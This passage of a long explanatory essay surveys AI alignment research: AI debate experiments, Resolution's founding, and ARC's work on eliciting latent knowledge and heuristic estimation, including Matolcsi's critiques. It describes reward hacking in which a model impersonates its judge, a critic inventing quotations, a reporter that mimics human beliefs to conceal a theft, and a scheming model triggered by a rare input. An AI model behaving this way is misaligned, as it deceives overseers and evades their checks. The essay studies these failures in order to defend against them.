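Other readers questioned the assumptions. One asked about cases where Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving answered that the two must be similar models, and that the guarantee fails if Alice is much stronger. Another asked about judges with a consistent bias, such as rating every gloomy claim as improbable. Irving called this a big issue and was especially concerned about safety research, because people love to believe that a new safety scheme might work.

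In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving still listed obfuscated arguments as an obstacle and said, "We don't have a good solution to this problem."

### What the experiments tested

Most later experiments tested the simpler question of whether a short debate improves a judge's answers. The results depended heavily on what the judge could see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies from 2024 that used language models as debaters. Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Kenton and colleagues also tested questions on which the debaters had no such advantage. On those questions, debate did not consistently produce better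 answers than the judge gave without it.

Two 2025 studies were fairly encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while hearing from a single AI adviser lowered it by 1.3%. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* tested the claim that the method depends on. Models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, but they sometimes produced better arguments for the position they did not hold.

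In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published one of the larger tests of debate with human judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each judge saw either one debate or, for comparison, a conversation with a single AI adviser told which answer to defend. About half the judges began with a false belief about the topic.

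| Judges | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One adviser | 51% | 49% |
| People | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Groups of people | Debate, then a weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |

The gain for people is real, but they were choosing between two answers, so 58% is not much better than guessing. Barnes had argued in 2025 that experiments should test whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, not whether it beats some alternative by a statistically significant margin. None of these results comes close to that standard. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 may be due to chance, but Carro and colleagues found no comparable benefit for AI judges in most settings. That matters because developers would need AI judges to train a model on millions of debates.

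*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests that an AI judge benefits from debate only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that manipulative rhetoric shifted human verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it.

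Debate was meant as a training method, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested it as one. The team at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on hard mathematics problems. A weaker model judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts. Such training often leads to reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task. Here, about 90% of the model's answers contained comments impersonating the judge by the time training was 30% complete.

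In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions, and earned a reward when the judge rejected them. The impersonation did not develop, and the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers used an answer key instead of a judge. The difference at the peak is small, but accuracy then held up, whereas without the critic it fell as training went on. This is the more useful result, because developers without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

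In early trials, the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the team limited it to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think critics will fool the judge unless developers restrict them in some such way. Even with the limit, a critic instructed to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them instead. When the team weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution.

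This is the best evidence so far that debate can improve training. We can learn little from it about obfuscated arguments, because the longest debates had three turns and the judge had only to decide whether a final answer was right. Irving told 80,000 Hours that current models can argue for only a few turns before their accuracy declines, while people can keep going for hours. If so, experimenters may not see the obfuscated arguments problem of 2020 clearly until models become better debaters.

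### From OpenAI to Resolution

Of the three people who proposed debate, only Irving stayed with it, partly because of a disagreement with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Irving recalled that the two sketched their views on blackboards at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected that a model trained on enough good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew more capable. Irving expected a sudden change once models passed human ability, because none of the training data would come from that situation.

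Irving found an example at DeepMind, his next employer. Around 2022, a model called Sparrow had learned to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Irving accepts that later models generalise better, but he thinks developers rely on this too heavily.

He then became chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written at AISI, describes how debate might fit into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The sketch had gaps, and AISI made filling them one of its new alignment team's research agendas.

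Even perfect debate would only ensure that training rewards the right behaviour. A model might still learn some other goal that earns the same rewards. UK AISI was optimistic that good rewards would help anyway. If training reliably explores enough of the possible behaviours, researchers can set a limit on the model's errors in use. The alignment team ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million research programme.

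In June 2026, Irving and several colleagues from AISI joined researchers from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how networks learn, to launch an organisation called Sequent. Two weeks later, Irving announced that it would be renamed Resolution, because they had discovered that a friend had founded a start-up called Sequent a month before them.

The founders wanted 40 to 80 staff within two years. They chose not to join an AI company because they thought safety research there had narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all experimental. They also wanted to be free to raise the alarm if they found only obstacles.

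Coefficient Giving confirmed its $160 million grant six weeks after the first conversation. The unconditional $108 million is nearly 29 times what the foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, gave MIRI in 2017. Resolution plans to pass a small part of the money on to other research groups.

### Can AI speed up the theory?

Theory has usually been too slow for people who expect superintelligence within a few years. Resolution argues that this has changed because AI systems can now do useful mathematics. Its launch post pointed to the recent disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. The founders, who write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", argue that automation should help theory even more than purely experimental work. AI agents can produce far more ideas than people can read, so researchers need a way to discard the bad ones. A theorist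 can discard an idea if the proof fails or if an experiment contradicts it.

A month before the launch, Irving had co-written a warning about such plans, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment of the next model's safety, even if none of them intended to deceive. Some research tasks have no clear standard of success, and people err in consistent ways when judging them. If developers train agents on those judgements, the remaining mistakes will be the ones people are least likely to catch. Agents may also make mistakes unlike human ones, or use arguments that people cannot follow.

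Combining evidence is particularly difficult when studies may share mistakes. Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and a researcher accepts what most of them find. If their errors are independent, that conclusion has a 2.8% chance of being wrong. If all three would be wrong for the same hidden reason, the chance is still 10%, and adding more such studies does not lower it. AI agents built from the same model are especially likely to share mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues write that existing oversight methods, including debate, may not work in such cases because they have no good way of combining related evidence.

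The 2018 paper raised a version of this worry, and it still has no answer eight years later. It also affects prover-estimator debate, because the simplest way to make an argument stable is to support it with many independent pieces of evidence, and someone has to judge whether the pieces are independent.

So far, automation has worked best where success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents worked on ten known failures and measured their progress with public benchmarks and automated tests. Citing Bowkis and colleagues, the paper cautions that the results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

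Resolution acknowledges the tension between the two positions. In its launch post, it discusses the warning, says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and admits that automation may not succeed in time. The history of its protocol supports both positions. The mistaken definition of stability made a theorem false, and other mathematicians were able to find the error and prove a corrected version. But no proof can show whether the questions people will need to ask a superintelligence have stable arguments.

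### What persistence bought

The 2020 failure was public, with worked examples and instructions for reproducing it. Barnes and Christiano also suggested that researchers either look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find flaws, or find ways to trust what a model has learned from data without proving each answer through debate. A capable newcomer could have continued the work from this public record.

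Three newcomers corrected the main theorem. Much of the experimental work also went on without Irving, at Google DeepMind, at universities and elsewhere. In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman presented a programme of debates between AI systems with a human moderator, which he described as a fork of the earlier work by Irving, Christiano, Amodei, Barnes and others. Experiments with debate would probably have continued even if Irving had left.

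The case that Irving's persistence mattered is much stronger for theoretical work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that earlier theoretical work on designing debates consisted mainly of the 2018 paper and the one on doubly-efficient debate, both of which Irving co-wrote. Prover-estimator debate takes the first of the two routes from 2020, with stable arguments as the restricted class. It wasn't published until five years later, and Irving was again an author. Brown-Cohen has since continued with *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), on how much human effort it takes to judge a debate.

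Irving also remembered how strict the early experiments had been. A newcomer who read only the encouraging results of 2024 could easily have concluded that the problem had gone away. Irving and Barnes knew that those studies would probably have missed it, and Irving could use government money, and later a large grant, to study the problem again.

None of this shows that debate will work for superintelligence. Irving's persistence produced a precise statement of the conditions under which it could work, about seven years after the proposal. It also produced an organisation with the money to find out whether those conditions ever hold. From 2020, Christiano instead studied how to get a model to report what it knows even when no argument could prove it to a person.

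## Eliciting latent knowledge and its successive restatements

Christiano worked at OpenAI on debate and on iterated amplification, a scheme for supervising strong models by splitting hard questions into easier ones. He left in early 2021 and founded ARC. In December 2021 he, Mark Xu of ARC and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published a long report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

### The diamond and the cameras

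The report describes a vault with a diamond in it. An AI operates the doors, locks and robot arms in sequences too complicated for the owner to follow. The AI contains a network, called the predictor, that takes a plan of action and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. The AI then chooses a plan whose predicted video the owner likes.

Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The video looks fine, so the owner approves. But the predictor may well represent the theft internally, because that information helps it predict the footage.

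To get at this knowledge, developers could train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on cases where people are confident of the answer, but two very different reporters could learn to give those answers. One is a direct translator, which puts the predictor's knowledge into words. The other is a human simulator, which answers with what a person watching the video would believe, so it disagrees with the translator only when that person is fooled.

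Training may even favour the human simulator over the intended direct translator. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and get 20 wrong because the video misled them. On these labels, the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and scores 100%, while the direct translator scores 99.8%.

ARC limited the goal to getting honest answers to straightforward questions, where the right answer is unambiguous and part of the model's latent knowledge. A solution would not have to determine what is good for the owner.

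### Builders and breakers

ARC's researchers structured their work on ELK as a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a possible world in which the training would produce a human simulator. That world doesn't have to be likely, as long as it is consistent and nobody can rule it out. The builder then repairs the proposal or starts again.

For example, the builder might propose choosing the simplest reporter that fits the labels. The breaker then describes a predictor whose concepts are so unlike ours that translating them takes more code than imitating a person. If the builder proposes hiring experts and giving them AI assistants to label harder cases, the breaker describes a reporter that imitates the experts, and a theft that even they would miss.

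Christiano chose this worst-case standard because he wanted a method that would keep working on systems nobody could yet test. A round of the game takes very little time and needs no experiments. But the standard rules out methods that might work well in practice, and a proposal may survive only because the breaker failed to think of a counterexample.

In early 2022 ARC invited the public to propose strategies, offering $5,000 to $50,000 for each. It judged the first 30 proposals, from 25 people, and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. By the end of the contest it had received 197 proposals and given 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

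The contest showed that outsiders could learn the problem quickly and contribute ideas that ARC thought worth paying for. Nobody won the top prize, and ARC continued to treat ELK as an open problem. When ARC launched another contest four years later, it described its earlier prizes as either more pedagogical or less central to its agenda.

Anyone could refute a particular proposal in this game, but no number of refutations could rule out the agenda, because there might still be a good proposal that no one had thought of. Experiments offered little help either. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes ELK as making sense as philosophy but being hard to turn into tests on current models.

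### Arguments that fall short of proof

ARC next proposed that developers could tell a real diamond from a picture of one if they knew why the predictor expected to see a diamond. This approach required a general account of what an explanation is. In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu published a paper on the presumption of independence, the assumption that two quantities are unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise.

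Mathematicians routinely make estimates by assuming that events are independent, then correcting for the ways they are related. For example, a number near *x* is prime with a probability of about 1/ln *x*, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the primality of *x* and *x* + 2 were independent, both would be prime with a probability of about 1/(ln *x*)², which adds up to roughly 6,200 such pairs below one million. But if *x* is an odd prime, *x* + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. When *x* is not divisible by 3, *x* + 2 is more likely to be, which lowers that chance somewhat. Correcting for all such effects raises the estimate to about 8,250, compared with a true number of 8,169.

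The same reasoning predicts that there are infinitely many of these pairs, which is the twin prime conjecture. This is a heuristic argument, so it gives a best guess that can be wrong. Applied carelessly to *x* and *x* + 1, it also predicts infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes. A further argument, that one of the two numbers is always even, corrects that prediction. ARC wanted a formal procedure, called an estimator, that would take a quantity and a list of such arguments and revise its estimate of the quantity with each argument. ARC could then apply the estimator to a neural network, treating the network as another mathematical object.

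ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from late 2022, divided the plan for ELK into three steps:

1. Make heuristic arguments formal, so that they can serve as explanations.
2. Find specific enough explanations for what a model does.
3. Check whether a particular case of the behaviour happened because of that explanation.

The post predicted significant progress on steps 1 and 3 within six months. It called step 2 the natural candidate for the main technical risk, because there was no simple reason to think that step was feasible.

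Step 3 became known as mechanistic anomaly detection. On an ordinary day in the vault, the explanation for the video is that the diamond is there and light from it reaches the camera. If a plan produces the same video in another way, that explanation no longer accounts for it, and the system raises an alarm. One weakness is that a harmless change, such as a new light bulb, could also trigger the alarm.

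This restatement replaced a question about what a model knows with one about what causes its outputs, which sounds more precise. It was no easier to refute because, as Winer wrote in 2026, no one had turned it into a well-defined conjecture. He added that he could not begin to say how the method would work. ARC had mostly put the method aside, though some of his colleagues remained optimistic.

### Failures too rare to sample

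ARC also pursued using explanations to estimate the probability of model behaviors too rare to show up in testing, a problem called low probability estimation. Suppose developers have a catastrophe detector, a slow but reliable program that labels an action as catastrophic or not, and can run it on only 10,000 inputs. If it flags none of the model's actions, they cannot tell whether the model causes a catastrophe once in 100,000 inputs or once in a trillion.

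ARC's estimates were numerical, so critics could check them for errors, and the early results were poor. David Matolcsi, a researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, reviewed them after leaving. His *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) reported that ARC's only practical method did worse than importance sampling, a standard technique in which researchers deliberately try inputs that make the event more likely, then correct for having done so.

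ARC had now lost a fair test against an existing method. Its next restatement made that kind of test the centre of the agenda.

### The matching sampling principle

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs and take the mean. ARC's *Competing with sampling*, published in November 2025, proposed that a method that reasons from the network's structure should always be able to do at least as well with the same amount of computing.

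Let *M*(*c*, *x*) be the output of a network with weights θ, where *c* is the question someone asks about it and *x* is a random input. Sampling 1/ε² inputs gives an average squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. The matching sampling principle states that for every type of network there is an estimator *G*, and for every choice of weights an explanation π not much longer than the weights themselves, such that *G* takes no longer than the sampling would and

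average over *c* of (*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − average over *x* of *M*(*c*, *x*))² ≤ ε² × average over *c* of the variance of *M*(*c*, *x*).

For instance, an output that is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise has a variance of 0.25. If ε is 0.01, the estimator can take as long as 10,000 runs would, and its typical error must be at most 0.005. The question *c* varies to prevent cheating, since an explanation of a single average could simply contain the answer.

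The estimator also has to be mechanistic, a word ARC has not fully defined. Roughly, it must never assume that the cases it hasn't examined resemble the ones it has. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs that someone tries. Sampling would put the average over all inputs at 1. A mechanistic estimator that assumes 0 by default would count only those 100 outputs and put the average near 0, unless it could explain why the network outputs 1. This requirement is useful, though counterintuitive, because a deceptive model would also look good on every input that anyone tries.

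ARC illustrates the possible gain over sampling with a detector that goes off only when three conditions hold. Each has a one-in-a-million chance, and it can be seen from the model's structure that they are independent, so the chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. It would take about 10¹⁸ sampled runs to see the detector go off, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them.

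These figures are rough, because a condition with a one-in-a-million chance would fail to appear in a million runs about 37% of the time. The assumption that the three conditions are independent matters far more. If they always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. An explanation that left out this connection would make the kind of event it was meant to detect seem much less likely than it is.

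The principle is also weaker than the example suggests. Sampling is no use for estimating the probability of rare catastrophes, so a method that only matches it is no use either. For an event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ and a budget of 10,000 runs, the error bound allows a squared error of 10⁻²², but an estimator that always answers zero has a squared error of only 10⁻³⁶. ARC hopes that a method good enough to match sampling on every network will greatly outperform it on trained ones, which have more structure to exploit, but the principle does not guarantee this.

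In a second version of the principle, an algorithm would follow the network's training and build up the explanation alongside it, at a similar cost. Developing a model would then cost about twice as much, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe. Winer adds a reason for following the training. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If a finished network's workings could be hidden like that, inspecting it would be hopeless.

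### Results on random networks

ARC began with problems that have no learned structure. One, about random halfspaces, is to estimate what fraction of a sphere remains after cutting it with random planes through its centre and keeping one side of each cut. ARC's algorithm adds one plane at a time and keeps a simple polynomial approximation of the remaining region. It competes with sampling in theory and in practice. Similar methods estimate how often a random logical formula is true. They also estimate the permanent, a quantity related to the determinant, of a random matrix of 1s and −1s. ARC had no general solution when the planes favoured some directions, or when a learning algorithm had produced them.

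Random networks came next. The simplest case is a neuron that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. If the input follows a standard bell curve, calculus gives the average output directly as 0.399, whereas an estimate from 10,000 random samples would typically be off by about 0.006. Deeper in a network, the values no longer follow a bell curve exactly. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method that carries extra statistics, called cumulants, from layer to layer. The first cumulants describe the averages and how pairs of neurons vary together, and higher ones describe relationships among three or more neurons.

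They proved that, for a fixed number of layers, the method can beat sampling by a factor equal to the network's width (the number of neurons in each layer). The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions and fairly demanding levels of accuracy. They also ran the method on networks 256 neurons wide. With two hidden layers, it needed about 1,000 times less computation than sampling, and with four, 10 to 100 times less. With eight, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling.

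The method also did well on rare events. On networks with four hidden layers, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. It outperformed every method in the comparison until the events were nearly 100 times rarer than that. This is much better than the early result that Matolcsi criticised, although that result concerned trained language models.

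All these comparisons count arithmetic operations. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, most of the running time goes on minor steps they had not optimised. They also used the method to train a small network to imitate another without running either on examples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees hold only for random networks and training makes a network less random.

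A random network does nothing useful and has no goals, so the main question is what happens when training adds structure. By late 2025, ARC had made substantial progress on one such case, a two-layer network with a very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer is trained. ARC had a way to write the explanation but was still looking for an efficient way to add up the resulting terms.

### Tiny networks that nobody can explain

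Even the smallest trained networks remain hard to interpret. Soon after Google DeepMind and Gao set out their opposing views on interpretability, ARC's *AlgZoo* offered researchers on the ambitious side a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, compared with far more than a billion in leading language models.

ARC had spent the most time on models that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

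| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | How well ARC understood it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 12,999 in 13,000 | Fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly |

For the smallest model, the researchers used the weights to work out where its decision boundary lies. The correct boundary is the line on which the two numbers are equal, and the model's boundary is off by a tiny angle. From this they calculated, without running the model, an error rate of about one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

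ARC also has a stricter test of understanding, called surprise accounting, which adds up every coincidence that the explanation leaves unexplained. The total is measured in bits, and one bit is as surprising as a coin landing heads. It should not exceed the amount of selection that went into finding the model. For the smallest model the total was about 40 bits, of which 22 came from two pairs of numbers being almost exactly equal. ARC was satisfied because training probably had to make them equal.

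This approach means checking the regions of the model's behaviour one by one, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the list. In the 432-parameter model, the researchers instead looked for neurons with a clear role. They found some that track the largest number so far, and others that track the largest number with one position left out. Using this principle, they built a model by hand that was 99% accurate. But most of the other neurons were too densely connected to interpret, and they could not turn what they knew into a good estimate of the trained model's accuracy. ARC would regard an estimate that matched sampling as a major breakthrough.

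In the comments on a later ARC post, someone reported calculating this model's accuracy exactly from its weights. The result, 0.953019, matched a sampled estimate to all six decimal places. A sampled estimate would normally differ slightly by chance, so the two may have used the same inputs. The code was private. Christiano wrote in the same discussion that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone and that ARC could not yet do it.

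### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve on ARC's methods for random networks. The warm-up round used eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, a depth at which those methods had started to fail. AIcrowd allowed each entry about 34 billion arithmetic operations per network, enough for very roughly 32,000 sampled inputs. Contestants could use any method, and ARC encouraged them to get help from language models. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

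Many participants published accounts of the first phase, and several did well by improving how they sampled inputs. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, ran every network on the same carefully spaced set of inputs, chosen without looking at the weights. The entry's score, which also rewards using less computation, was 4.2 times better than plain sampling's. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes adjusting random inputs so that their averages and covariances were exactly right. The covariance step alone halved the error with almost no extra computation, and the improved sampling worked better than the author's attempts to refine an analytic method.

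The published entries don't show that sampling won, because they are unrepresentative. *A technique census of Phase 1* explains that contestants competing for the score prizes had a reason to keep quiet. One participant looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that had beaten their own, nearly all without a write-up.

The second phase offered $100,000 in prizes, on top of $50,000 for the first, and closed on 17 October 2026. When it opened, the organisers were still re-running the first-phase entries on fresh networks, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The new networks had 16 layers of 1,024 neurons. They were deeper than the warm-up networks, but their ratio of depth to width was half as large. Wu and colleagues conjecture that this ratio determines how large their method's error can get. One entry, *Complementary Errors Beat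 Either Branch* (2026), averaged an analytic estimate and a sampled one, giving the analytic estimate three-quarters of the weight, and reduced the baseline error by about 25%.

ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* state that ARC is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants. This preference is reasonable for a prize meant to advance ARC's research, but the score prizes test ARC's expectation better because ARC has no discretion over them.

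### ARC without Christiano, and his return

Christiano was away from ARC's leadership for much of this work. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ARC had already shrunk in 2023, when Barnes's team, which tested models for dangerous abilities, became a separate organisation, METR. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, ran what remained of ARC.

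The agenda continued to advance. Neyman, who had first come to ARC as an intern in 2022, thought that conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 was the fastest he had seen. Most of the new results came from this period, and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project helped fund them. This suggests that ARC could manage without Christiano's daily leadership, though not necessarily without his involvement, since he and Hilton were joint senior authors of the 2026 paper on random networks and he helped organise the challenge.

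Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in the summer of 2026, and Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that he planned to spend the next six months mainly on the research agenda while still working for the government one day a week. He thought most alignment research was worth doing but might all fail together on superhuman systems, and he considered ARC's approach the most promising backup.

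The first of two bets Christiano described is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. A simulation of billiard balls may show them gathering at one side of the table, or a search program may succeed 99% of the time when a simple analysis predicts 1%. In essentially every such case, he argued, people have eventually found an analysis that agrees with the result. Neural networks are the exception so far. Researchers can measure how often a language model solves a certain kind of maths problem, but cannot deduce the rate from its weights. Christiano believes networks differ from other computations only in being more complex.

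Christiano's second bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon it explains. Mathematicians discover and explain patterns by hand. Training finds far more complicated patterns automatically, so perhaps a similar automatic search could find their explanations. He called this bet much riskier than the first and gave it less than even odds.

The history of mathematics supports the first bet better than the second. People wrote the billiard simulation and the search program, so they knew from the start how each step worked, whereas nobody designs the steps inside a trained network. Winer conceded that ARC did not fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning learned structure into an explanation.

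### Matolcsi's obstacles and the answers

Matolcsi's criticisms are worth taking seriously because he spent more than a year on the agenda and ARC supported him in publishing them. He had volunteered to explain ARC's plans to the public, but he never understood them well enough to describe them in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu. He left because he had come to believe that the ambitious version had almost no chance of working. He compared the work to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool while another laid the road in New York.

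Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the model. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and no analysis of the weights will reveal a deeper reason. An explanation of the model has to take some such facts as given. But if it can also take as given that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, it can never be used to detect a model that is pretending. Matolcsi could not see how to decide which facts an explanation should be allowed to take as given.

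After his return, Christiano replied that ARC's position had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation, and accepts brute facts only about data from the outside world. It prefers the simplest facts that are sufficient. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, while the claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts would not select it. This position is clearer than the one Matolcsi had available, but ARC has not tested it on a trained language model.

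Matolcsi also worried that the search for good explanations could waste effort. A model may encode that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two facts. The search might then use its whole budget rediscovering gravity and never reach the part of the model that plans to deceive. Christiano answered that the explanation now has a fixed size, about that of the model, and only has to capture the structure that training created in the model. The estimator works out the remaining details when someone asks a question, and gets more accurate the longer it runs.

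Matolcsi discussed rare events using an old example of Christiano's. A scheming model might behave perfectly until it sees the prime factors of a particular 617-digit number, which nobody can calculate today. Those factors have practically no chance of appearing in any realistic set of test inputs, so even a perfect estimate of that chance would be too small to influence training.

He also pointed out that correlations between input features may exist only in the world, not in the model's weights. Suppose a model turns dangerous when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each quality appears in two of 10,000 prompts. If these qualities were independent, all three would appear together in about one prompt in 125 billion. But people who write unkind prompts may well write untrue ones too, and studying the model's weights would not reveal how often. ARC replied that it only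 needs to know as much about such correlations as the model does. Matolcsi spent a year trying to understand what that meant. If it meant extracting the model's own beliefs about when to turn dangerous, he argued, ARC would again have to solve ELK.

Christiano came close to confirming this when a reader asked how the finished method would expose a model that was trying to take over. He said developers would ask for the probability that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated, and that number would jump when an attempt began. The method would never report that the model was "trying" to do anything. He added that this approach fails if the model could take over in a way that no investigation would notice, and that such cases would require further philosophical work. The vault example has the same problem, because a picture of the diamond in front of the camera would hide a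 theft.

When Matolcsi's posts appeared, an ARC researcher gave a more limited defence, arguing that if ARC could convincingly apply heuristic arguments to neural networks at all, the result would probably be useful for something, even if the larger plan failed. After further discussion, he agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic use in alignment could avoid the problem of brute facts about data, but he still preferred to work out what an explanation is first.

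### What would count as failure

The matching sampling principle is hard to refute. It asserts that a good estimator exists for every type of network, so failing to find one doesn't disprove it. Disproving it would require a proof that some type of network has no such estimator, which is impossible without an exact definition of "mechanistic". The first bet is hard to refute for the same reason. Matolcsi noted that ARC could find no simple reason to believe the Hadamard conjecture, a claim about square grids of 1s and −1s that most mathematicians expect to be true. ARC was left to suppose that either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed a simple reason for it.

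The particular cases are different because outsiders can check whether an estimator for deep random networks or for the 432-parameter model matches sampling. ARC's researchers have also stated in advance what would discourage them. Winer wrote that continued failure to understand simple examples of learned structure would be "a huge red flag". Christiano is prepared to give up on a method if it scales worse than training, and thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months. The 2022 plan also promised news in six months, but it had no benchmark that could show it had fallen behind.

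ARC gained this clarity partly by postponing the questions that made ELK difficult. In 2021 the central case was a person fooled by what the cameras showed. The current work assumes a reliable catastrophe detector and a known distribution of inputs, and leaves real data and undetectable tampering for later. Winer writes that ARC has spent very little time on real data. ARC will still have to answer the postponed questions if its estimators succeed on small trained networks, though it will have good reason to stop before reaching them if the estimators fail.

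## What the champions said about their chances

The champions' public statements mostly suggest that overconfidence was not what kept their agendas going. Several said their own work might well fail, and a few gave numbers. The numbers are hard to compare because they are estimates of different things: the chance that humanity will survive advanced AI, the chance that an agenda will reach its goal, and how much the work lowers the overall risk.

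### Yudkowsky and Soares lose hope

Yudkowsky did not originally defend his work as a long shot. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), he wrote that anyone who plans a life around a one in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff is almost certain to fail. If a project had only a tiny chance of affecting humanity's fate, he thought people should be able to find another with a medium-sized chance. When a reader asked about odds of 10%, someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that 10% was much too high to leave out of a major decision, but that building a life around it would still feel uncomfortable.

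Around that time Yudkowsky also checked a calculation from a talk about the case for MIRI's work. The speaker had multiplied four numbers: an 80% chance that advanced AI arrives, an 80% chance that it kills everyone if it has no safeguards, a 40% chance that people build the safeguards, and a 30% chance that current work is the reason they succeed. The product is just under 8%. Yudkowsky did not endorse every number, but he thought odds of this size were a sensible reason to act, as they are for the founder of an internet start-up. A critic replied that a donor would need the 30% to mean that humanity survives if MIRI gets the money and dies if it doesn't, which is a much stronger claim.

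Soares was gloomier from the start. In 2014 the *Financial Times* reported his view that people had only a 5% chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. According to a MIRI colleague, his estimate rose above 10% after he was impressed by the spirit of cooperation at a conference in Puerto Rico, but later fell again.

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares explained that MIRI had given up on its engineering-heavy research because the work was moving too slowly for the time he thought was left. He gave no odds, but he still had some hope for the theory. He did not know whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard or MIRI had done the work badly. He thought no better of other people's approaches than he had before.

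On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and should aim to die with dignity. The date made some readers wonder whether he was serious. In a comment approved by Yudkowsky and Soares, a colleague explained that only the title and one answer at the end were jokes. Yudkowsky recalled that he had worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when the chance of survival seemed around 50%.

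He proposed measuring each contribution by how much it raises the logarithm of the odds of survival. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and one bit of progress doubles them. One bit raises a 50% chance of survival to 67%, but raises a 1% chance only to about 2%. By this measure people always have a reason to continue, but much less reason to exhaust themselves once the odds are very low.

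Yudkowsky also rejected a common excuse for backing a doubtful plan, that its supporters may as well assume it will work because everyone will die if it doesn't. He thought people who make one such assumption go on to make more. If each has a one in five chance of being true, someone who makes three is planning for a world that has less than a 1% chance of being the real one.

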